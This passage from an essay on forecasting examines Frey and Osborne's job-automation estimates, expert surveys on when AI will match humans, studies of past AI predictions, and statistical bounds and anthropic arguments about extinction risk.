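
| Occupation | Label given by hand | Score | High risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping clerks | None | 0.98 | Yes |
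| Waiters | Not automatable | 0.94 | Yes |
| Light truck and delivery drivers | Automatable | 0.69 | No |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | Not automatable | 0.69 | No |
| Surveyors | Automatable | 0.38 | No |
| Application software developers | None | 0.042 | No |

The model's results for waiters and surveyors differed from the labels it was trained on. Frey and Osborne intended this, because they expected the classifier to correct some mistakes in their labels. But delivery drivers and housekeeping cleaners received the same score despite having opposite labels, so the ratings probably miss something that affects whether a job can be automated.

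Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on a random half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this 100 times. Given one random occupation labelled automatable and one labelled non-automatable, the classifier gives the automatable one the higher score about 89 percent of the time. This shows that the labels are consistent with the nine ratings, but not that they are right, because the test compares the model with the same experts' opinions, and only on the occupations they found easiest to judge. A later working paper, *Behind the headline number*, finds major problems in the method and advises readers in its subtitle not to rely on the predictions.

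### A possibility that people read as a forecast

Frey and Osborne wrote that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance. They also used the 2010 mix of jobs, so the study doesn't cover new kinds of work or jobs in which machines take over some tasks and leave the worker with more time for others.

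Public debate left out most of these qualifications. American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* describes the paper as predicting that 47 percent of American jobs could be lost. In 2015 the BBC used the scores in an online tool called "Will a robot take your job?", according to a case study for the REF, the UK's national assessment of university research. Sandberg calls the 47 percent claim "widely cited (and misunderstood)".

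The paper is partly to blame for being read as a forecast, because it makes a vague one. It says that high-risk jobs could be automated over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two", and suggests reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, with machines likely to replace workers in the highest-scoring occupations relatively soon. Nothing in the method supports this timeline, because the experts who supplied the labels judged what equipment could already do, and nobody asked them when firms would buy it.

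### Why another study found 9 percent

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) argued in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* that machines replace tasks rather than whole occupations. They used a survey in which workers reported what they did at work. They assigned Frey and Osborne's scores to the American workers in the survey, estimated how the scores varied with workers' tasks and other characteristics, and used this relationship to calculate a new score for each worker.

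The survey recorded only broad groups of occupations, so each worker could match several of the 2013 scores. Arntz and colleagues first gave all the possible scores equal weight, fitted the model, and then gave more weight to the scores closest to its predictions. They repeated this until the weights stopped changing. Only 9 percent of American workers scored 70 percent or more. Across 21 countries, the share also averaged 9 percent and ranged from 6 percent in Korea and Estonia to 12 percent in Germany and Austria.

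They argue that the figure is lower because people in supposedly high-risk occupations often do things that are hard to automate. For example, only 24 percent of bookkeeping clerks do their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. The same is true of only 4 percent of shop salespeople, whom Frey and Osborne scored at 0.92.

Arntz and colleagues are right that bookkeeping clerks don't all do the same job. But software may still replace a clerk who talks to colleagues about invoices if it makes those conversations unnecessary. Frey and Osborne point out that self-service machines have replaced many cashiers, even though cashiers deal with customers face to face. Engineers also often simplify a task before they automate it. The warehouse robot company Kiva, for example, put bar-code stickers on the floor so that its robots didn't have to work out their location from their surroundings.

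Part of the gap between 47 and 9 percent may also come from the statistical method. A model that predicts scores imperfectly tends to move extreme scores towards the middle, and even a small move can greatly change a result that depends on a cut-off. If everyone's score fell from 0.75 to 0.65, the share of workers at high risk would fall from 100 percent to zero. The new model also used education, gender and income, so two clerks with identical tasks could get different scores because only one had a degree.

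In *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) responded to the lower estimates. The Institute for the Future of Work's summary of their response also gives a later OECD estimate, which put 14 percent of jobs at high risk, meaning above 70 percent, and another 32 percent of jobs at a risk of between 50 and 70 percent. If the OECD had set its threshold for high risk at 50 percent, its figure would have been 46 percent, almost the same as Frey and Osborne's.

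Frey later told the New Statesman that his and Osborne's prediction was still the most methodologically solid available. He complained that the OECD had not published enough data to show that differences between workers in the same occupation explained its lower estimate. His complaint is reasonable, but better data on workers would still not show how many of them will lose their jobs.

Arntz and colleagues give three reasons not to treat their own 9 percent estimate as a forecast of job losses. Firms are slow to adopt new technology, as they were with electricity. Workers can switch to other tasks when a machine takes over some of their old ones. New technology also creates jobs, both in making it and in firms that sell more because their costs have fallen. These reasons also apply to the 47 percent estimate, and would do so even if everyone agreed on which jobs machines could do.

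### The authors' second look

Ten years after their original paper, Frey and Osborne (2023) reconsidered their estimates in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, in light of systems that produce text and images. They thought their three obstacles to automation would mostly remain. Frey told Fortune (2023) that such systems were suited to "sequels rather than breakthroughs", because someone who wants something entirely new doesn't know what to ask for. AI also still worked better in structured places such as automated warehouses than on the open road.

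In an article for the University of Oxford, Frey and Osborne predicted that many jobs would be automated, but not because of the latest generative AI. There and in the Oxford Internet Institute's announcement of their reappraisal, they expected the obstacles to automation they had identified in 2013 to persist "in the absence of major breakthroughs". This condition makes the prediction about obstacles hard to refute, since anyone can call a large enough improvement a breakthrough.

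Some of the original rankings now look wrong. The model gave mathematicians a score of 0.047 and application software developers 0.042, mainly because both jobs require originality. Heavy truck drivers scored 0.79. AI has since advanced especially fast in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. The nine ratings did not include ease of checking. As with Bostrom's hardware forecast, the assumption about how AI would work turned out to be the least accurate part.

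### What happened to the exposed jobs

Employment fell in some high-risk occupations and rose in others. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the number of bookkeeping clerks fell from about 1.7 million in 2010 to about 1.5 million in 2023, and the number of telemarketers, who had the highest score, fell by more than half. The number of accountants and auditors, whom the researchers had labelled automatable, rose from about 1.1 million to 1.4 million, and the number of heavy truck drivers rose from about 1.5 million to 2 million.

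Those increases are evidence against the suggestion that machines would replace workers in the highest-scoring jobs relatively soon. They don't refute the claim that machines could do the work, since firms may not have wanted to buy them. The decline in bookkeeping is only weak evidence for the method, because ordinary accounting software was already reducing the need for clerks before 2013.

More recent research focuses on young workers, whom firms can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. In *No Widespread Displacement*, published in August 2026, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. An earlier version of their research, from 2025, gave software development and customer service as examples of exposed jobs. Frey and Osborne had put neither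 in their high-risk group, and had given customer service representatives a score of 0.55.

A gap of 19 percent doesn't mean that 19 percent of these young people lost their jobs, because it is measured relative to their peers. The gap would be the same whether employment in the exposed jobs fell from 100 to 81 while their peers' employment stayed at 100, or stayed at 100 while their peers' employment rose to about 123. The gap could also have causes other than AI. Technology companies, which employ many of the young workers in exposed jobs, hired fewer people after interest rates rose in 2022.

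The effect on employment appears smaller in the survey of executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The two findings could both be right if the effect is concentrated among beginners in a few occupations, because it would then hardly show up in a survey of whole firms. A fall in entry-level hiring could still become important later, because firms that train fewer beginners will eventually have fewer experienced workers.

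### From what could happen to what will

A simple calculation shows how much a forecaster needs to know besides what machines can do. Suppose machines take over a share a of the work in an occupation, and demand for its services becomes q times as large as before. If everyone works the same hours as before, employment changes from 1 to:

q × (1 − a)

If software does half of all bookkeeping and demand stays the same, half the jobs disappear. If demand rises by 20 percent, 40 percent of the jobs disappear. If cheaper bookkeeping leads firms to buy twice as much of it, employment doesn't change. Frey and Osborne's method gives no estimate of the change in demand (q). It gives only a rough idea of how large the automated share (a) could become, and no date by which that might happen.

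Job losses could also exceed 47 percent, because the estimate depends on what experts in 2013 thought would be difficult to automate. An unexpected advance can expose jobs that once looked safe, as software developers have discovered. Exploratory engineers can base their bounds on well-tested physics, but no comparable theory explains which human abilities will be hard to copy.

Studies of this kind are still useful for deciding which occupations to watch and where workers might need retraining. To forecast employment, researchers would also have to estimate cost, adoption and demand, and specify a date. If Frey and Osborne had predicted the number of bookkeeping clerks in 2023, for example, readers could have checked the prediction against employment data.

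## Surveys of experts

Frey and Osborne relied on experts to judge which jobs machines could already do. Other researchers have asked experts directly for dates and probabilities. FHI began with questionnaires at its own conferences, and people connected with it later helped run much larger surveys of AI researchers.

### The 2008 risk survey

In July 2008 FHI held a conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom 2008) reports the results of an informal questionnaire in which participants gave their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median estimate for human extinction from any cause was 19 percent. The table gives the median for each cause.

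| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
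| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |

Participants seem to have thought that an AI disaster big enough to kill a billion people would kill everyone, since their median estimate was 5 percent both for a billion deaths and for extinction. They thought a natural pandemic would probably kill a million people, but put the chance of one killing everyone at 1 in 2,000.

If the causes were independent, and one counted nuclear wars only as part of all wars, the listed dangers would give about a 16 percent chance of extinction. The other three percentage points could reflect unlisted dangers, such as asteroid impacts, which some participants suggested. But the medians of separate questions need not be consistent with each other, so the gap may not be meaningful.

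Sandberg and Bostrom advise treating the results with caution. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the medians may be too high. They also mention unpacking bias, the tendency to give a possibility a higher total probability when it is split into parts. Their report doesn't give the number of respondents or the response rate, and the respondents, who were attending a conference on catastrophes, probably worried about them more than most people do. Nanotechnology weapons tied with AI as the top-ranked risk, which suggests that the answers depended a good deal on what this group was discussing in 2008.

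### Dates from conference audiences

FHI held its first conference devoted to AI in January 2011. The conference's Machine Intelligence Survey asked participants for the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. The median answers of the 35 respondents were 2028, 2050 and 2150. According to Sandberg, an early manuscript of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* circulated at the conference, so some respondents had probably read their hosts' arguments.

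The philosopher Vincent Müller then ran a broader survey with Bostrom in 2012 and 2013. They asked four groups when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, if science continued without major disruption (Müller and Bostrom 2025, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*).

| Group | Replies | Response rate | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
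|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy of AI | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The largest group had come to Oxford for meetings about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual tasks as well as people. People who doubt that anyone will build AGI rarely attend such meetings. However, the most cited authors who replied gave a 50 percent date only ten years later, so the choice of audience may have mattered less than expected. This is uncertain because 71 of the 100 authors in that group didn't reply.

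### All tasks or all occupations

In 2016 Grace, Dafoe and three colleagues wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, rather than polling conference audiences. Of the 1,634 researchers they contacted, 352 (21 percent) replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the results and defines high-level machine intelligence as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of reaching that point by 2061.

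Other respondents, chosen at random, answered a question about "full automation of labour", the point at which people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Their 50 percent date was 2138, 77 years later than the first group's.

Respondents gave later dates for machines doing every occupation than for machines doing every task. This order makes no sense, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The difference was even starker among respondents asked for probabilities instead of dates. AI Impacts reported in 2017 that their median probability of machines reaching this level within twenty years was 10 percent for all tasks and 0.01 percent for all occupations.

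The order of the questions may partly explain why respondents asked about occupations gave later dates than those asked about tasks. The researchers first asked about particular occupations, such as surgeon, then asked respondents to name an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over, and only then asked about all occupations. A respondent who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than one who has only read the words "every task". The later dates may be better because these respondents thought about concrete cases. But they may also have considered whether anyone would accept a robot surgeon, although the question told them to consider only feasibility.

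There was also a smaller framing effect. People gave earlier dates when given a probability and asked for a year than when given a year and asked for a probability.

### How many answers become one curve

Each respondent in these surveys gave three points, such as the years for a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance. For each person, the researchers fitted a gamma distribution, a flexible curve that starts at zero today and climbs towards 100 percent. They then averaged the curves:

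F(t) = (F1(t) + F2(t) + … + Fn(t))/n

Here F1(t) is the first person's probability that the event will have happened within t years, and n is the number of people. The combined 50 percent date is the year in which F(t) reaches 0.5.

Averaging researchers' probabilities, rather than their 50 percent dates, keeps one extreme answer from dominating the result. Suppose three researchers give a technology a 50 percent chance of arriving within 10, 30 and 200 years respectively, and each puts the probability of arrival within t years at 1 − 2^(−t/m), where m is that researcher's 50 percent date in years from now. The average of their probabilities reaches 50 percent after about 31 years. If the most sceptical researcher changes her answer from 200 years to 1,000, this moves only to about 36 years, whereas the average of the three dates jumps from 80 years to 347.

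The choice of method can still change the forecast. In the 2016 survey, the median respondent gave full automation of labour a 50 percent chance within 100 years, while the averaged curve reached 50 percent at 122 years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reconsiders the choice, and AI Impacts has published the code so that others can try different methods.

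A single curve also hides how much people disagree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites a 2025 survey that asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems, by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at about 81 percent or higher, and another quarter put it at about 30 percent or lower.

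### The dates move closer

AI Impacts has repeated the 2016 survey three times with nearly the same questions. Other researchers ran a follow-up in 2019, but AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that they changed many of the questions, including the definition of high-level machine intelligence, which makes comparison difficult.

| Year of survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% date, all tasks | 50% date, all occupations |
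|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The largest change in forecasts came in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and then GPT-4. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, found that the forecast date for all tasks had moved 13 years earlier and the date for all occupations 48 years earlier. AI Impacts had also widened the survey from two publication venues to six, so the two groups of respondents were not the same.

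AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, then removed people it had invited by mistake, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. AI Impacts does not know why the two dates are still 56 years apart, but thinks that the different definitions and wording contribute.

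In eight years the expected wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years to 18. Forecasters who use their information well should move their dates later about as often as earlier, because they have already allowed for any change they could foresee. All three revisions moved the date earlier, which suggests that researchers kept underestimating progress, although three is a small number and the respondents changed. The latest answers are nearly two years old and underrepresent researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples.

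A looser definition gives very different results. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, describes an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. By that definition, 22 percent thought AGI already existed, and another 24 percent expected it within two years. Just over half thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, but the contrast with 2042 is large, and much of it probably comes from the word "every" in the AI Impacts definition.

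### Milestones that have come due

Nobody can yet score the forecasts for 2042 or 2061, but the 2016 survey also covered 32 narrower milestones. The forecast dates for some of these have passed, and machines have reached others early. Deciding when machines reached a milestone takes some judgement, because few developers have tested their systems under the exact conditions in the survey.

| Milestone | 50% date in the 2016 survey | What happened |
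|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | About 2020 | The program Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019, though not at the World Series |
| Fold laundry as fast and as well as shop staff | About 2022 | Robots were still much slower in 2022 |
| Write simple, readable Python programs | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex could do this in 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do this by 2023 |
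| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | About 2050 | In 2025 DeepSeek reported a score of 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best student scored 90 |

The researchers' forecasts were fairly accurate for poker, too pessimistic by about three years for writing and programming, and too pessimistic by about 25 years for competition mathematics. They were too optimistic about laundry. Frey and Osborne's scores also underestimated progress in programming and mathematics.

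More recent forecasts show the same problem over a much shorter period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* asked a panel of experts how well AI would do on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14 percent accuracy in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent.

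The dates for all tasks are not necessarily too late as well. "Every task" includes folding laundry, and machines can do everything only once they can do the task that takes longest to automate.

### What Armstrong and Sotala found

People had been predicting dates for human-level AI long before these surveys. In 2012 Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examined such predictions in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. MIRI had collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of the 95 to a single year in which the person seemed to expect human-level AI, which took some judgement when the prediction was vague or gave a range.

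The predictions varied considerably, but more than a third placed AI's arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. That range is convenient for predictors because it is near enough to interest people but too far off for anyone to check soon. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before they would otherwise die, and found no support for it.

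Armstrong and Sotala's most striking claim was that expert predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and like earlier predictions that had already failed. In 2016 Grace found that the comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The public dataset did not record who was an expert, and they had misread a column that recorded how each person arrived at the prediction, for instance by appealing to an expert's authority.

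AI Impacts then corrected the dataset and sorted the predictors by occupation. People working on AGI tended to give earlier dates than other AI researchers. People who made public predictions also tended to give earlier dates than similar people who answered surveys, perhaps because people with exciting views are more likely to publish them. Predictions therefore did vary by field, though the earlier ones are not necessarily more accurate.

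Even after the correction, one reason for doubt remains, which is that forecasters may habitually put AI about twenty years away. AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 put AI about equally far in the future, although many of the earlier dates had passed or were close. I don't think this habit explains the surveys well, although the waits of 24 and 18 years in the 2023 and 2024 surveys fall within the range where older predictions clustered. The habit would keep the wait at about twenty years, but the surveyed wait started at 45 years and fell by more than three years for each year that passed.

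### When an expert's judgement deserves trust

Armstrong, Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was also at FHI, returned to the subject in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), a detailed study of five well-known cases. One was the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field of AI its name. The organisers thought ten scientists could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. Though they were among the world's leading experts on computers, they were badly overconfident. Another case was the 1960s criticism of AI by Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher whom many AI researchers dismissed but who turned out to be largely right about the limits of the methods of his day.

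Another case was a set of predictions for 2009 by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Volunteers judged about 42 percent of them true or mostly true, whereas Kurzweil put his success rate at 86 percent. Some of the volunteers' verdicts were debatable, but a gap that large is a good reason not to let forecasters grade their own predictions.

Armstrong and his colleagues explain the failures with research by the psychologist James Shanteau on the kinds of work in which experts perform well. The main conditions that favour good judgement are:

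- The expert does much the same task many times.
- She quickly learns whether she was right.
- She can break the problem into parts and analyse them objectively.
- Experts agree about what they are looking at.

A chess player meets most of these conditions. People who know how to build AI systems still lack feedback on their predictions of when human-level AI will arrive, as other long-range forecasters do, and they work in a field that disagrees about what intelligence is.

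They also distinguish between grind and insight. Grind is steady effort on a problem that people already know how to tackle, such as building a skyscraper or perhaps improving a chip. Insight requires a new idea, so forecasting it runs into Popper's difficulty with future knowledge again. Experts can often estimate how long grind will take, but they have no good way to predict when an insight will come. Each respondent's date for human-level AI therefore depends on how they divide the remaining work between the two, and the surveys discussed here mostly record the date without the reasoning behind it.

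Armstrong and his colleagues recommend explicit models over expert judgement alone, because other people can see and challenge a model's assumptions. They also think most predictors should admit more uncertainty. Scored forecasting tournaments are another attempt to give forecasters the feedback they lack.

### Who answers, and what the answers are worth

The surveys' best-known result is from 2023, when the median researcher put a 5 percent chance on future AI progress causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. In the 2024 survey, the median answer to the general question was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines that reported the 2023 result as a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. Those headlines left out disempowerment, which a respondent might think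 more likely than extinction.

Most of the people AI Impacts contacts never reply, and those who worry about AI may be more likely to take part. Across three versions of the question in 2024, 51 percent of 1,489 respondents, or about 760 people, put the risk at 10 percent or higher. Among all 19,874 people invited, the share could in principle be anywhere from about 4 percent, if everyone else thought the risk was lower, to about 96 percent, if everyone else thought it was at least 10 percent.

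Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the real bias is much smaller. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95 percent of the people who answered any question reached the end. AI Impacts also paid respondents to attract people with no special interest in the topic. Only 10.3 percent of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of machines smarter than people. Among those who had thought about the subject little or very little, the median estimate of the risk was still 5 percent.

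She also compared the people who replied with those who didn't. Women replied at about 66 percent of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates replied at 84 percent of the average rate and tended to expect earlier dates and higher risks, so correcting for their lower response rate would make the results more alarming. The comparison is good evidence that AI safety enthusiasts did not produce the 5 percent figure, but it can't rule out other differences between people who answer surveys and people who don't. Such differences could affect the latest survey more, because the response rate fell from 21 to 10 percent.

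In another survey, O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns, and only 3 percent named existential risk as the main one. The response rate was just 4 percent. This result and the findings above could both be right, because a researcher can think there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and still mention misinformation first, since she sees it every day. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 83 percent of respondents thought AI's potential to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46 percent thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals.

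Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates and does not claim that they are reliable. She defends the surveys partly by arguing that governments have to guess anyway when they decide whether to hurry or regulate a technology. The guesses of thousands of fairly well-informed people may be better than the unstated guesses of a few officials. That is a reasonable defence of conducting the surveys, but it doesn't justify planning around 2042, when the same survey gives 2098 for a question that should have an earlier answer.

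Her other defence is stronger. The surveys show that some people who work in AI worry about existential risk, despite frequent claims that none do. Even assuming that no one who didn't reply would put the risk at 10 percent or more, some 760 researchers with papers at leading venues do. Surveys are a good way to find out what these researchers believe, though they may be wrong about the risk.

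## Estimating the probability of catastrophes that have never happened

Surveys record what people believe about extinction. For natural hazards, researchers can also use humanity's long survival as evidence, which puts a fairly firm upper limit on the risk. Bostrom took some comfort in this. Estimates for engineered pandemics and advanced AI still depend largely on judgement.

### What 200,000 years of survival show

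*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the age of humanity to estimate the natural risk of extinction. This method covers unidentified dangers as well as known ones, whereas adding up the probabilities of individual hazards would require a complete list, and nobody could be sure of having one.

Suppose the chance of extinction is the same small number, m, every year. By the formula that Tarsney used for how long effects last, the chance of surviving T years is about:

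e^(−mT)

*Homo sapiens* is at least 200,000 years old. If m were 1 in 14,000, mT would be about 14.3, and the chance of surviving this long would be e^(−14.3), or about six in ten million, so a rate this high is very hard to believe.

The formula also works backwards. If L is the smallest chance of survival that a researcher is willing to put down to luck, the highest rate she can accept is:

m = ln(1/L)/T

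| Start of the record | Years survived | Highest yearly rate if L is 1 in 10 | Highest yearly rate if L is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossils | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

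The highest rate in the table is equivalent to about 0.7 percent per century and the lowest to about 0.01 percent.

L measures how badly a given rate explains humanity's survival, not the probability that the limit is wrong, so someone with strong independent reasons to believe in a high rate could still believe in it. The fossil record gives no such reasons. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report that the typical human or near-human species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossils. Asteroids at least five kilometres wide hit Earth about once every 6 million years, and mass extinctions have occurred about once every 30 million. Huge volcanic eruptions may be much more common, with a recent estimate of one every 17,000 years, but humanity survived the most severe one of the past two million years, about 74,000 years ago.

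These limits apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or declined. For a new danger, T is the time since it appeared. People have lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years. If L is 1 in 10, that record allows an extinction rate of up to 2.8 percent a year, and a rate that high would make extinction within a century very likely. For a technology invented tomorrow, T is zero, and e^0 is 1 whatever the value of m, so the record sets no upper limit on the rate.

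Snyder-Beattie and colleagues still think that man-made risks are probably larger than natural ones. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If he was right, and one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious upper limit on natural risk. However, the 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, and Kennedy's figure is a politician's impression. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their case is far more speculative.

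### Evidence that only survivors can see

Nobody could look back on a history in which humanity died out, so people may have been bound to find a long record of survival, however dangerous the world is. This would be an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because people can see evidence only in worlds where someone exists to see it.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) gave an extreme example of this worry in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* They wrote that Earth's survival doesn't seem to rule out even a cosmic catastrophe that typically sterilises a region of space every 10,000 years, since Earth may simply have been lucky. They then looked for evidence free of the bias.

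Researchers can estimate the risk of most cosmic catastrophes by looking at whether they have happened to other planets. If Mars had collapsed into a black hole, for example, people would still be here to notice. This method fails for vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which empty space drops to a lower energy state and a destructive bubble spreads at the speed of light. Because light from the bubble could not arrive before the bubble itself, nobody could see it coming or observe that it had destroyed somewhere else.

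To put an upper limit on this risk, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of Earth's formation, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were common, few regions of space would last long enough to form planets so late, and most observers would live on planets that formed early. They took an existing estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time t and multiplied it by e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average wait for a catastrophe. If τ were one billion years, a planet that formed after nine billion years would get only e^(−4), or about 1/55, of the weight of one that formed after five billion, so Earth's late formation would be very surprising. They concluded with 99.9 percent confidence that τ is more than 1.1 billion years.

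In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, the physicist Adrian Kent replied that for most catastrophes, a planet's formation date is no evidence of how often they happen. If the danger begins only once a planet has formed, as with asteroids, late planets are as likely as early ones to survive to any given age, so the factor e^(−t/τ) has no justification. Kent is right about asteroids, supernovae and most of the other catastrophes. His objection is less damaging for vacuum decay, which would also stop later planets from forming, and this is the one case for which Tegmark and Bostrom really needed the argument.

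### The anthropic shadow

The same worry could apply to lesser disasters that humanity might survive. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that historical records make such disasters look rarer than they are. In their example, a giant eruption has a 50 percent chance of happening in a million years, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving it.

Suppose 1,000 inhabited planets each have a 1 in 2 chance of an eruption, and 500 of them have one. If people survive on only 50 of those, 550 planets are still inhabited, and 1 in 11 of them has an eruption in its past. The true chance was 5.5 times as high. This factor grows as the disaster gets deadlier. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that we should have no confidence in historical estimates for events that would certainly kill everyone.

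Their arithmetic is correct, but Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that their conclusion, which many people who worked on existential risk took for granted for years, doesn't follow. The calculation starts from a known chance of eruption and works out what survivors will see, whereas people on Earth know what is in the record and want to find the chance of eruption.

Suppose they are unsure whether they live in a dangerous world, where the chance of an eruption is 50 percent, or a quiet one, where it is 10 percent. They consider the two equally likely. The chance of surviving an eruption is still 10 percent. The table divides 2,000 equally likely histories, 1,000 from each kind of world.

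| What happened | Dangerous world | Quiet world | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| No eruption | 500 | 900 | 36% |
| Eruption, people survived | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| Eruption, people died out | 450 | 90 | 83% |

People should put the chance that their world is dangerous at 36 percent if they find no eruption in their record, and at 83 percent if they find one. Neither number would change if eruptions never killed anyone, because the deaths remove nine-tenths of the eruption histories from each kind of world and leave the proportions unchanged.

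The reasoning works for longer records too. If the chance of an eruption in each period is p and the chance of surviving one is q, a particular history with k survived eruptions in n periods has a probability of:

p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k) × q^k

The last factor is the same for every value of p, so it doesn't affect the estimate of p. As Ćirković and colleagues argued, survivors do see fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, but survival is also evidence of a low rate, and the two effects cancel.

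Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's geology from a planet with no risk of extinction. Her existence never depended on what happened on Earth, so she can treat Earth's record as ordinary evidence. A person on Earth who knows the same facts has no reason to reach a different conclusion.

*Against anthropic shadow*, an earlier forum post by Toby Crisford, makes a similar case with a game of Russian roulette. A player picks at random between two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. If she plans to keep the same gun for a second round, she has about a 50 percent chance of surviving both. If she plans to switch, she has to use the dangerous gun once, and her chance is about 1 in 1,000. Yet someone who thinks survival is no evidence about which gun she has, because the dead can't reflect on it, should be indifferent between keeping and switching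 after the first round.

In an EA Forum discussion that Eli Rose (2024) opened under the title of Thomas's paper, Lukas Finnveden pointed out that the two effects don't always cancel exactly for someone who reasons as if she were a random draw from all observers. In his example, with two planets and disasters that kill everyone, reasoning this way raises the probability of the dangerous hypothesis from 35.7 to 38.5 percent. Another participant, Trammell, attributed the difference to a separate puzzle, the doomsday argument, according to which people should expect to live in a world with relatively few observers. Finnveden found this explanation convincing. To get the full shadow back, each person would have to treat herself as a random draw only from people at the same stage of their own planet's history, and neither Finnveden nor Trammell could point to anyone who had defended that rule.

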